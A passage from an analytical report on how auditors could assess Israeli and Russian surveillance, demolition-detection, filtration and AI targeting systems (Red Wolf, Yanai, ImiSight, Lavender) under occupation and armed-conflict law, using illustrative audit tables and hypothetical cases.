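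The most detailed account of how Red Wolf works comes from a soldier who spoke to Breaking the Silence. A soldier enters a resident's identity number and the screen shows a colour. Green means the person goes through a security check and moves on. Yellow means the system doesn't recognise the person, and the soldier has to phone the district office for instructions. Red means the person is wanted, so the soldier locks the turnstile and calls for an arrest. About ten cameras also photograph everyone who enters. Soldiers match these photographs to identity numbers until the software recognises the face automatically, and after that someone who crosses regularly may show up green before handing over papers. The soldier's battalion held a competition to see who could add the most new names, as other units did with the phone app Blue Wolf.

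Amnesty International reports that two other members of the military, unconnected with this soldier, confirmed how the system works. Amnesty dates the testimony to 2020 but describes Red Wolf as new in 2022, so an auditor should treat the system's starting date as uncertain.

The sources disagree about what happens to someone the system doesn't recognise. Amnesty International's press release says such people "will be denied passage", while the full report says only that the system "may" deny them entry. Eyad, who lives in the Tel Rumeida neighbourhood, told the researchers that soldiers can stop you going home because your name is not in the database. But a soldier called a yellow result "a computer bug". He had never really seen one, and had never seen a red one. He also said that Palestinians could use openings elsewhere. The people he remembered turning back had no identity documents.

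Both men could be right, since they may be describing different years or different soldiers. The soldier's account counts against the idea that software alone decides who passes, because he opened the turnstile himself by pressing a button. For now, an auditor should record the number of refusals caused by non-recognition as undetermined. An auditor could determine that number from a log showing the colour, time, soldier's action and reason for each refusal. If soldiers did refuse people for not being in the database, that would be hard to defend under Article 12, because a missing record is not evidence that someone is dangerous.

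Palestinians are the only residents of H2 who have to use the checkpoints, while settlers travel on other roads. An auditor can confirm this in a day with a map and two volunteers, without any logs.

Article 27 of the Convention requires an army to treat all *protected persons* with the same consideration. Read literally, this covers differences in treatment among Palestinians but not between Palestinians and settlers, who aren't protected persons. The ban on discrimination in the Covenant has no such limit, and the ICJ relied on it in 2024 when it found that Israel's rules on residence permits, movement and building discriminated against Palestinians. The Court did not examine Red Wolf, but a checkpoint that only one group must use is part of the regime it did examine, so an auditor who accepts that the Covenant applies can record a breach without seeing the software.

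Article 27 fits another allegation much better. An activist from the group Youth Against Settlements told Amnesty International that about ten of its members could not enter one area, and that soldiers threw them out when they recognised them. Here the comparison is between protected persons with different political opinions, a distinction the article names. The army might answer that each of the ten was dangerous. To test that, an auditor would ask for a written, reasoned order for each person, and for the number of appeals the army had heard and allowed.

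Amnesty's researchers decided not to speak to Israeli officials during their research, citing the risk of leaks and the risk to themselves. They sent a letter inviting a response on 19 April 2023 and had received no reply when they published about two weeks later. The army then told the New York Times, as The Times of Israel reports, that it made "significant efforts to minimize harm" to Palestinians' routine. It would not discuss its operational capabilities when asked about face recognition. An interview published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the researchers' side as acknowledging that they could not examine the software up close. So neither side has published any figures from the system.

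The army's strongest argument is probably speed. Before soldiers had such tools, they telephoned an operator in a "war room" who could search Wolf Pack, the army's central database on Palestinians, and people often waited a very long time. The soldier thought that recognition made crossing shorter "in theory". Turnstile timestamps would show whether it did, and volunteers with stopwatches in the queue could measure it more roughly. Both measurements should include people whom soldiers turned away. Otherwise the average wait could fall because soldiers refused more people quickly.

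### Yanai and the meaning of unusual movement

Checkpoints are only part of the control over movement. The UN counts 942 checkpoints and barriers across the West Bank, according to Middle East Monitor's *UN says Israel's 942 checkpoints, barriers in occupied West Bank restrict Palestinian movement* (2026). The Israeli army has begun to watch the large areas of open ground between them with a system called Yanai.

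The Israeli broadcaster N12 reported on Yanai in September 2026. Mikaelov (2026), in *Заметил угрозу — сразу направил силы* ("Spotted a threat, sent forces at once"), summarised that report for Israel's Russian-language Channel 9. The Palestinian Information Center's *عينٌ رقمية* (2026) ("A digital eye") relied on the Palestinian news agency Shehab, which credited an Israeli report. The accounts match closely and quote only Israeli military sources, so an auditor should treat them as one source.

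According to these reports, Yanai combines data from cameras, thermal sensors, radar and drones. Software looks for unusual movement, such as someone planting a bomb, throwing stones or trying to enter a guarded area, and sends the coordinates to soldiers and patrol vehicles. It also filters out some of the false alarms caused by cars, farm machinery, animals and plants. The army first used it a year earlier in its Ephraim regional brigade and is now extending it to other operations rooms in the West Bank. A human observer still watches the screens, and the Palestinian Information Center, which is hostile to the system, accepts that nothing published suggests that Yanai decides when to use force.

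The Center asks who defines "unusual", and an auditor should start with the same question. Suppose the army closes the olive groves outside Mara's town for two years and then reopens them. Software trained on footage from those years, when nobody walked there at dawn, will flag her father's first trip back to his trees. The flag would be technically correct, but the trip is unusual only because the army closed the groves. It isn't public whether Yanai learns from past footage or follows fixed rules. An auditor could find out from the training period and the list of alert types.

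Article 12 applies when a patrol stops someone. For each place, an auditor would want the number of alerts, how many led to a stop, how long the stops lasted and what the soldiers found. The data may already exist. Mikaelov reports that Yanai keeps a digital record of the stages of each incident for officers to study afterwards.

An army representative also said that faster reactions would help to preserve normal life for the region's residents. This claim can be tested once the army specifies which residents it means. Article 27's duty to protect people from violence covers Palestinians whom settlers attack. The Hebron activist Issa Amro told the New York Times that many Palestinians were angry that the cameras seemed not to be used against Israeli extremists. If Yanai works as described, it could detect a group of settlers walking towards a village at night as easily as a Palestinian walking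 towards a settlement. An auditor could compare how often each kind of approach raised an alert and how soon a patrol arrived. A large gap would be strong evidence of discrimination. If the army refused to release its logs, residents' dated reports of attacks would supply part of the comparison.

The place a sensor protects matters for the same reason. Israel National News' *Beit Aryeh-Ofarim's new eyes in the sky* (2026) describes an autonomous drone that will patrol outside the fence of a West Bank settlement, detect movement in the dark and send live updates to security forces. Palestinians may be farming or walking on that land. An auditor who shares the ICJ's doubt that protecting a settlement is a legitimate aim would have to ask whose lives an alert protects and whose access to land it restricts. Stopping an armed attack on families is a legitimate purpose wherever they live, but keeping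 farmers off the hillside for the settlement's convenience is not.

The army could argue that sensors let it restrict fewer people, because it has less need to close a road if a patrol can reach one suspicious person. This would be a real gain under Article 12. The Ephraim brigade has had Yanai for a year, so outside auditors can check whether the UN's counts of barriers have changed differently in its area than in neighbouring areas since then. If the barriers stayed, the army has added Yanai to its existing controls rather than replacing any of them.

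### ImiSight and demolitions

Israeli forces demolish Palestinian homes on several grounds, only one of which has much to do with image analysis. At Nur Shams, a refugee camp in the north of the West Bank, the army cited a "clear and necessary operational need" (AFP, carried by SpaceWar). In August 2026 it blew up the home of a man who had died the month before in a clash with settlers (L'Orient Today, *Israel demolishes home of slain Palestinian involved in deadly West Bank clash*, 2026). In the village of Umm al-Khair, it said the structures it demolished were illegal (ABC News, *Mounting home demolitions and settler attacks plunge a Palestinian village into crisis*).

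At Nur Shams the army invoked the exception in Article 53, so an auditor would ask which operation required the destruction of each building and whether a less destructive option would have worked. Demolishing the family home raises the question of collective punishment. Demolition for lack of a permit has nothing to do with military operations, and Israel treats it as ordinary planning enforcement under the law in force in the territory. That argument is serious when a building is about to collapse into a road, but much weaker where the authorities make permits almost impossible for one group to get. The ICJ found in 2024 that Israel's planning policy was discriminatory.

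Israel reportedly uses a tool called ImiSight for this last kind of demolition. *Israel weaponises AI for West Bank demolitions* (2026), an Al Jazeera article from September reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, describes ImiSight as monitoring large areas of land and picking out changes that officials can use to justify demolitions. Al Jazeera took this from the Turkish outlet PalDigital, which cited activists and Israeli media. PalDigital had reported in July that Israel first used the tool against Bedouin citizens in the Negev desert and had since brought it to the West Bank. The article calls ImiSight a product of the arms manufacturer Rafael, but it also says that ImiSight had not answered a request for comment, which suggests that ImiSight is a company. The Israeli army had not replied either.

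Other sources support parts of this chain. Yagna's *Israel Land Authority cracks down on bedouin Negev land encroachment* reports that Israel used AI and aerial scans to find unauthorised structures in the Negev, which is inside Israel and so not covered by occupation law. *The government is establishing a new enforcement unit*, by Peace Now, an Israeli group that opposes settlements, describes a request for 21 posts to set up a West Bank unit of the Israel Land Authority. It notes that the Authority's AI detection tools "may also be used" there. Al Jazeera quotes Peace Now on the tools but leaves out "may". It also dates the unit to April 2025, while Peace Now, apparently writing in September 2025, describes the funding request as still before a parliamentary committee.

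The evidence shows that the Land Authority has such tools and that a West Bank unit was at least planned. Only PalDigital reports ImiSight in use in the West Bank, and no source identifies a home there that officials demolished after an automated alert. An auditor should record as undetermined whether such alerts have led to demolitions in the West Bank.

Demolition totals don't fill the gap. World Israel News' *Illegal Arab construction in Judea, Samaria plummets amid stricter enforcement* cites a pro-enforcement report, according to which Israel demolished 602 structures in Area C in the first ten months of 2024 and 306 in all of 2023. Peace Now counts more than 1,000 demolitions in each of the two years before it wrote. The counts may cover different areas or kinds of structure. Both show a steep rise, but it began before the Land Authority's unit could have had much effect. Peace Now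 offers the more ordinary explanation that the existing inspection unit grew, with its budget rising from 16.9 million shekels in 2021 to 26.5 million in 2024 and its approved staff from 54 to 67.

A record for each building would settle how much the tool matters. It would give the date of the alert, who checked the image, when officials issued the order, when the family received notice, whether it objected, and the date of any demolition. If, for example, 400 of 700 demolitions followed an alert, the tool would matter a great deal. The records should also cover alerts about unauthorised settler outposts and what officials did about them.

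The interval between alert and notice may matter as much as the number of alerts. Israeli Military Order 1797, issued in 2018, lets inspectors remove an unlicensed "new" structure 96 hours after giving notice. A house counts as new if its occupants have lived there for less than 30 days. A yearly survey would miss most houses during those 30 days, but software that compares images every week would detect nearly all of them. Faster detection could move families from a slower procedure that gives them time to find a lawyer into one that lasts four days. An auditor can look for this effect, without knowing which software was used, by checking whether the share of demolitions under Order 1797 has grown.

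Demolition can also contribute to a forcible transfer under Article 49. Amnesty International concluded in June 2026 that Israel had committed the war crime of unlawful deportation or transfer against Bedouin and herding communities in Area C. It blamed state-backed settler violence as well as the destruction of homes. Software may have played little part in many of these departures. To assess its role, auditors would have to interview each household that left and put the attacks, closures, demolition notices and departure in order by date. If a family fled after armed men came at night, and only later received a notice based on an aerial image, the image did not cause the family to leave.

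### Russian filtration

Russia's screening of Ukrainian civilians combined control over movement with questioning and detention. Russian officials and their local allies began it in early 2022, screening people fleeing the fighting, notably around Mariupol, and others living in or travelling through areas they controlled. The UN human rights office told the Security Council in September 2022 that officers searched people's bodies, belongings and telephones, and took photographs and fingerprints. They also questioned people about relatives and political views. Some civilians spent nights in cars or unequipped buildings while they waited. The office said that people suspected of pro-Ukrainian views, or of ties to the Ukrainian state or army, risked detention and torture.

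Russia's ambassador rejected the term at the same meeting. He said people went through registration, and compared it with the checks on Ukrainian refugees in Poland and other European countries. Some steps are similar, since Polish border officials also take fingerprints. But Poland was admitting people to its own territory, while Russian officers were deciding whether Ukrainians could move within Ukraine. The Ukrainians they checked also risked being sent to prison camps for opinions found on their phones, a risk the refugees did not face.

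Very little public evidence shows what software the officers used, or whether it matched faces and fingerprints against earlier databases, so auditors of filtration mostly have to examine the procedure. Many people received a stamped and dated slip recording that officers had fingerprinted them. If auditors collect enough slips, they can work out when and where filtration took place. They can also estimate roughly how long people waited by comparing the date on each slip with when its holder joined the queue, which many can recall.

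In its 2025 judgment on Ukraine, the European Court of Human Rights considered filtration screening together with the displacement of civilians. It found an administrative practice that violated the right to respect for private and family life and the home. The court uses "administrative practice" to mean repeated violations that the authorities tolerate, so the finding concerns the system rather than misconduct by a few officers. Because the judges found no valid legal basis for the measures, they did not need to assess how well officers had distinguished fighters from civilians.

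The judgment leaves an auditor with much to establish under the Geneva Convention. The central fact under Article 49 is where people could go afterwards. In Human Rights Watch's report *We Had No Choice* (2022), witnesses said the only way out of danger led to Russia. Russia maintains that people travelled there willingly. For each convoy, an auditor would want to know which destinations were offered and whether a route to Ukrainian-controlled territory was open that day. The scale is also uncertain. In July 2022 the US State Department estimated that Russia had forcibly deported between 900,000 and 1.6 million Ukrainians, and only Russia's own lists could narrow that range.

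Article 78 applies to people who "failed" and whom officers then held. The useful figures are how many people failed, the reasons recorded, how many people received a written decision, how many appeals a review body heard, and how many it allowed. If thousands failed and nobody could appeal, Russia breached the article even if all of them were dangerous.

Later Russian measures depend more on residence papers. A presidential decree of March 2025 required Ukrainian citizens without a legal basis for staying in Russia to regularise their status or leave by 10 September that year. Russia counts the occupied regions as its own territory, so people could be treated as foreigners in their home towns under the decree. The decree falls outside the judgment, which covers events only up to September 2022, but Article 49 applies. The number of residents who left, or whom officials expelled, because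 they had not taken Russian papers would be direct evidence of forcible transfer.

### When the software applies a discriminatory rule correctly

An occupier could answer much of this by commissioning an accuracy audit. Suppose the army near Mara's town requires residents to have a special permit to use the main road, while settlers use a parallel road with no checks. In one month residents try to cross 100,000 times, and the turnstile blocks 2,000 of those attempts.

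| Reason recorded | Refusals | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit does not cover the road | 1,700 | 180 | 0 |
| Face not recognised | 150 | 80 | 75 |
| Card expired | 140 | 20 | 0 |
| Wanted for questioning | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Auditors check every case and find that the only mistakes were the refusals of 150 people who had valid papers but whose faces the software failed to recognise. The turnstile therefore followed the army's rules in 99.85% of attempts. If engineers corrected every error, the refusal rate would fall from 2% to 1.85%, and 1,850 refusals would remain.

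Auditors need to compare refusal rates for people making the same journey, which are 2% for residents and zero for settlers. The usual test for bias compares a system's error rates for different groups, but settlers never go through the turnstile, so they have no error rate. The 2% is an underestimate because residents without permits soon stop coming, and the auditors would need a survey to find out how many.

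Of 280 appeals, 75 (27%) succeeded, and every successful appeal concerned a software error. The review body corrects mistakes in applying the permit rule but never considers whether the rule itself is lawful, so the success rate makes the appeals process look better than it is.

The accuracy audit shows that the 1,700 refusals under the permit rule were deliberate, so no commander can blame them on a system fault. If the rule is discriminatory, a high accuracy figure strengthens the case for a breach.

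The army could still defend the rule by arguing that the distinction rests on citizenship and security risk, not ethnicity, and that states routinely treat their own nationals differently. An accuracy figure can't support or refute that argument, so an auditor would examine whether the army considers each person's risk and whether it could protect the road by checking everyone. Israel's High Court faced a similar dispute over Route 443, a West Bank road that the army had closed to Palestinian vehicles after shootings. In 2009 the court ruled that the total ban exceeded the commander's powers and was disproportionate, without requiring proof that soldiers had ever stopped the wrong car.

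Audits of building surveys can miss discrimination in a similar way. Suppose that software finds 95% of unauthorised structures, whoever built them, and flags 570 Palestinian buildings and 380 in settler outposts. Inspectors then demolish 285 of the flagged Palestinian buildings (50%) and 19 of the flagged outpost buildings (5%). An audit of the software alone would show equal detection rates and miss the discrimination in demolitions.

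## Auditing the selection of people for attack

If the soldier who sees Mara's score of 0.87 passes her name to the officers who choose targets, the army may try to kill her. Two bodies of rules could govern that decision, and a killing that complies with one may violate the other, so an auditor has to determine which rules apply before testing the software.

### Law enforcement or the conduct of hostilities

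Police work under law enforcement rules, which come mostly from human rights law. They may kill someone intentionally only when nothing else will protect life, and they must arrest a suspect if they can. Soldiers in battle work under the rules on the conduct of hostilities, which let them attack enemy fighters at any time, even when the fighters pose no immediate danger. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions such as checking who the target is, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

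The rules on hostilities and on law enforcement both require proportionality, but Ferraro cites an expert who explains that the word means something different in each. In hostilities it protects bystanders, while in law enforcement it also protects the suspect, because officers may not kill even a dangerous person if a non-lethal method would work.

The treaties contain very little on which rules apply in occupied territory. The ICRC's experts rejected the view that a single set of rules must apply throughout the territory at all times. A majority treated law enforcement rules as the default, which gives way when the threat clearly comes from the occupied state's forces or from armed groups allied to them. They also agreed that the default gives way only if there is real fighting, and that an occupier cannot turn a police operation into a battle by choosing to use a missile.

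The experts disagreed about when the army may attack members of armed groups that have no link to the occupied state. Some held that it must wait until such a group is organised enough to mount concerted operations and the violence reaches a certain intensity. Until then, attacking its members would be an unlawful attack on civilians, except for individuals taking a direct part in other hostilities. Others replied that no occupier would wait that long. Most thought that once the hostilities rules apply to a group, the army may use them against its members anywhere in the territory, but two would limit the rules to the place and duration of the fighting.

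Mara's town is quiet and the army patrols it freely, so law enforcement rules apply. In Gaza in October 2023, Israel was fighting an organised force of many thousands, and the hostilities rules clearly governed its attacks on that force. The West Bank is harder to classify. Israeli soldiers routinely arrest people there, which suggests law enforcement, but since 2023 the army has also carried out air strikes on armed groups in the north. For each strike, an auditor would need to know how intense the local fighting was and whether soldiers had recently made arrests in the same streets. Recent arrests would make it hard for the army to argue that it could not have arrested the target.

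How much the software's accuracy matters depends on which rules apply. Under law enforcement rules, an army that killed people because of scores estimating their membership of an armed group would act unlawfully even if every score were right, because such a score is almost no evidence of whether someone is about to kill. Under the hostilities rules, membership can make someone a lawful target, so an auditor has to examine how the system defines and detects it.

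### The Targeted Killings judgment

In December 2006, in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, usually called the Targeted Killings judgment, Israel's High Court ruled on a petition to ban the army's practice of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The court held that the lawfulness of each killing depends on its circumstances, so it neither banned nor approved the practice.

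The judges treated members of Palestinian armed groups as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. They read "direct part" broadly enough to include people who plan attacks or send others to carry them out. A member who commits one attack after another does not regain protection by resting in between. But someone who sells the group food or medicine, or gives it general financial support, keeps protection.

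The court then added conditions. The army needs well-founded information about the person's identity and activities. It may not kill someone it could arrest without too much risk to soldiers or bystanders. The harm to other civilians must be proportionate. After each attack, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person.

| Audit question | Law enforcement | Targeted Killings judgment | Conduct of hostilities |
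|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies killing this person? | A threat to life that nothing else will stop | A direct part in hostilities, on well-founded information | Membership of a fighting force, or a direct part in hostilities |
| Did the army have to consider arrest? | Yes | Yes, where feasible | Usually not, though some lawyers disagree |
| What must happen afterwards? | An investigation of every killing | An independent investigation of every such attack | An investigation of suspected violations |

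The ICRC's experts clearly rejected this "mixed model". Some argued that states would never accept it, because the rules on hostilities allow an army to target enemy fighters because of their status, without showing that they pose an immediate threat. An auditor writing for Israeli readers can still use the judgment, because it is Israeli law. Israel could answer that the court had in mind individual operations against named people, and that the war in Gaza since 2023 is an ordinary armed conflict. That argument is much weaker in the West Bank, where the army can make arrests.

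### What +972 and Local Call reported

Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the most detailed account of Israeli targeting software. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had worked directly with AI targeting tools. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces the investigation.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings to attack. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the Israeli army's targeting directorate uses it to process drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance data. An earlier +972 report, summarised by The Conversation, described it as generating targets "almost automatically". Human Rights Watch (2024) lists family homes of suspected militants among its targets, along with "power targets", large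 civilian structures that the army reportedly attacks to shock residents into pressuring Hamas. The law does not recognise power targets as a category, and a building is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The full list of inputs is not public. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar machine that raises a person's rating for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often.

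Human Rights Watch cites a 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI, which it believes describes Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The method, "positive unlabelled learning", starts with people whom the army already suspects and a much larger group about whom it has no confirmed information. The program looks for people in the larger group who resemble the suspects. Unlike the simple classifier that scored Mara, it is trained without examples marked "not a member", so its training data include no confirmed civilians.

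According to Abraham's sources, the army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had built a case against each one. After 7 October 2023 it decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found the system 90% accurate. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The meaning of the reported 10% error rate depends on how the staff drew the sample and what they counted as an error. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

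Where's Daddy, a tracking program, then alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function. The tool reportedly tracks telephones, which people in a war often lose, share or replace. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his telephone to a son, a brother or another man. This error could carry through every later step, so that the army tracked the wrong man to his own home.

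The sources disagree about dates. One officer said that mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions. Others said that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and that the tracking programs covered everyone on them a few weeks later. If the first officer is right, most of these strikes took place before the reported approval. Abraham attributes thousands of deaths to the program's decisions, but an auditor would need the strike files, not just the number of people marked, to establish how many people the army attacked and why.

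### The army's account and the dispute since 2024

In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is a militant, and said analysts must examine each target independently. IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, is the army's fullest public account. It adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says neither Lavender nor Habsora may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

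The statement about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. Both accounts could be literally true if "Lavender" is the name of a database and a separate program scores the people in it. An auditor should therefore ask whether any software that reads from or writes to the database produces a score.

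Much of the remaining dispute is about how the tools are used in practice. The army denies that its tools select targets autonomously, while Abraham's sources mainly describe officers who accepted the tools' results with little checking. The written procedures may forbid this, but that does not show that officers followed them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

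The argument resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military or intelligence whistleblowers. Because Abraham worked on both the film and the 2024 investigation, some witnesses may appear in both, so an auditor should not add the 24 to the earlier six.

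*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the army denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, or ignoring the outcomes of strikes. According to *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026), the army also objected that some witnesses lacked the standing to describe these matters. That objection is fair when a junior analyst describes a general's decision, but much weaker when an officer describes his own checks.

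Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about Lavender. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that finds Lavender violates the law of armed conflict. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Neustein replies in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026) that foreign pressure to finish the war quickly left Israel no time for manual work, and that without Lavender, Israel would have flattened whole areas. She assumes that Lavender generated targets on a huge scale, which the army denies.

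Time pressure matters legally because the duty is to take *feasible* precautions. An officer who sees a rocket crew preparing to fire may have seconds to decide, but an army planning to attack a junior militant asleep at home usually has hours or days, so a shortage of analysts is a much weaker excuse for skipping checks. Human Rights Watch accepts that an army may attack a valid target at home if the attack meets all the other requirements.

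The army also says that its tools protect civilians. It told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. The think tank RUSI judges in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the systems.

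### Why a label is not a legal status

"Affiliated with an armed group" could describe a rocket crew's commander, the group's accountant, a fighter who left two years ago or the nurse who treated him. The rules on the conduct of hostilities treat these people differently. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, someone is a targetable member of an armed group only if their continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities. The United States and many military lawyers use a wider test, which can include a cook who belongs to the group's armed wing. Neither test covers people who merely work for a government that the group runs, or who are related to its members.

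Israel's published definition is closer to the wider test. Under that definition, lawful targets are members of an organised armed group "like Hamas's military wing" and people who directly participate in hostilities. The army told the Guardian that its legal policy had not changed during the war. Abraham's sources, however, said that the category kept changing in practice. B. said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative sometimes included police officers and civil defence personnel. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.

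Israel has long argued that many of Gaza's police are also fighters, while a UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2009 that the police were a civilian force. Some officers surely belonged to the armed wing. But an army that uses the whole police force as examples of fighters in its training data assumes that every officer is one, and the software then looks for more people who resemble them.

A broader definition can put many more civilians at risk without lowering the measured accuracy. Suppose the army near Mara's town runs its software under two definitions. The narrow one covers people who fight for the group, and the broad one adds the group's civil servants, police and ambulance workers, none of whom fight.

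| | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged people who fit the label | 900 | 2,700 |
| Accuracy against the label | 90% | 90% |
| Flagged people who fight | 900 | 1,200 |
| Flagged people who do not fight | 100 | 1,800 |

Staff who check a sample against the label will report 90% accuracy under both the narrow and the broad label. But under the broad label, only 40% of the people flagged are lawful targets, and the list contains eighteen times as many civilians as under the narrow one. An accuracy figure reported without the definition is almost useless for a legal audit. The check that Abraham describes measured affiliation with Hamas, so the auditor would need the written instructions staff followed in deciding whom to count as affiliated.

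A person's status also changes with time. One source said that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two. A fighter who has left for good is a civilian again, so a database has to record the date of each piece of evidence and what would remove a person from the list. Wounded fighters who can no longer defend themselves, and fighters who surrender, are also protected. Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, points out that a facial recognition system can identify someone but cannot determine whether any of these protections applies.

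Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025), in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, note that if software confuses one enemy soldier with another, the attack still hits a lawful target. If the person hit is a civilian, the attack's legality depends on whether the army did everything feasible to verify the target, since the law does not require certainty. Like Zwanenburg, they suggest that relying on overly unreliable recognition software could itself make the attack unlawful.

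### The records an auditor would ask for

Most of the disagreement between the army and its former officers concerns facts that the army's own files could establish.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Each definition of "operative", "member" or "affiliated", with its dates and the lawyer who approved it | Whether the label matched a lawful category on the day of each strike |
| The training labels and the instructions for assigning them | Whether staff counted police, civil defence workers or former members as fighters |
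| A log of score thresholds, with the time, author and reason for each change | Whether the threshold followed the evidence or the demand for targets |
| Permitted civilian harm by type of target and date | Whether commanders worked to a fixed allowance |
| The file for each strike, with the evidence, approvals, weapon and expected civilian deaths | Whether an analyst and a commander assessed this person and this attack |
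| The review after each strike | Who died, whether the target was there, and what the army changed |

Dates matter because all these settings interact. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets. Suppose a log records a threshold of 80 on most days, but somebody lowered it to 70 on nine of the eleven days when fewer than 50 names remained by noon. If no new intelligence had arrived about the people who scored between 70 and 79, the shortage is the most likely explanation for the change. The army could reply that it lowered the threshold only to give its analysts more leads to examine, and auditors could check this against the strike files.

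A fixed limit on civilian deaths can restrain commanders or give them permission to kill. General Peter Gersten, who helped to run the American campaign against Islamic State, said he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The usual limit for low-level commanders was zero. Abraham's sources, by contrast, said Israeli officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians with each junior militant without weighing the individual case. The Israeli army says it assesses every strike separately.

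The approval records could test both accounts. Suppose commanders received 600 requests to strike junior militants, approved all 560 with an expected toll of 15 or fewer, and refused all 40 above that. The sharp cut-off would suggest that they applied the limit mechanically, because commanders who weighed each target would probably have refused some strikes with an expected toll of eight. Refusals spread across the range would support the army's account.

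The auditor should also test how the army estimated the number of civilians present. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the army's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for. But if targeting officers relied on such figures after hundreds of thousands of people had fled south, they would have badly underestimated how many people were in the homes where the displaced were sheltering. Comparing the expected and actual deaths for each strike would reveal such an error.

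The army is right that the law judges commanders on what they knew before a strike, without hindsight. This protects an officer who made a reasonable mistake. But if an army reviews 50 strikes and finds that the target was absent in 12, its commanders know about the problem before they approve the next strike. An army that does not review its strikes denies its commanders this knowledge, so an auditor should ask for the date of each review as well as its findings.

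### Reviewing decision-support software as a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty duty binds Russia and Ukraine but not Israel or the United States, though the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons. In a 2006 guide, the ICRC says the duty arguably applies to every state, because an army cannot follow the law without knowing whether its weapons comply. Relatively few states are known to carry out such reviews, which makes it difficult to show that the duty is customary law. An auditor therefore cannot safely record a breach of Article 36 against Israel, but can still ask whether Israel carried out a review and what the review covered.

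Commentators also disagree about whether the article covers software that only advises. Human Rights Watch says that Lavender and the Gospel are not weapons, because a human separately decides on each attack and carries it out, though the law still governs their use. Zwanenburg takes a similar view of most biometric systems. On a narrow reading, the article does not require review of a database that helps an analyst find documents.

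The argument for a wider duty relies on the words "method of warfare", which the ICRC's guide takes to include the way an army intends to use a weapon under its doctrine and operating procedures. Abraham's sources described a procedure that combined a list of scored people, an alert when each one reached home, a standing allowance for civilian deaths and an unguided bomb. The bomb was not new, but the combination was arguably a new method of warfare, even if the list and the alerts were not weapons.

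An auditor could ask whether the same people would have been on the list of people to attack without the software. If analysts would have found them anyway, only faster or slower, the software was mostly an administrative aid. But if their selection depended on the software's score, it was part of the method of attack, and there is a good case for reviewing it.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender began as an auxiliary tool and that the army approved its automatic use only after the sample check. On that account, the software may not have changed, but its function had, so a new legal review was due when the army gave its approval. The reviewers would have asked whether affiliation was the right category to measure, which was assumed in the sample check. A later change to the definition or the threshold could call for another review.

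Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews. An auditor examining Russian targeting software in Ukraine could establish that Russia had a duty to review the software if it fell within the article, but the lack of a published review would not prove that Russia had not done one. Without a witness or a leaked document, the finding on whether Russia met that duty would be undetermined.

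## Getting evidence with and without access to the system

The number of findings left "undetermined" depends largely on how much access the auditor has to the system. An army might let auditors read the code, training data and logs, and question staff. Failing that, a company that sold the army software or computing power may open its own records. Auditors with neither kind of access rely on leaks, testimony, photographs, network measurements, satellite images and public contracts. Nearly all the public evidence about Israeli and Russian systems has come from these outside sources.

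### Full access

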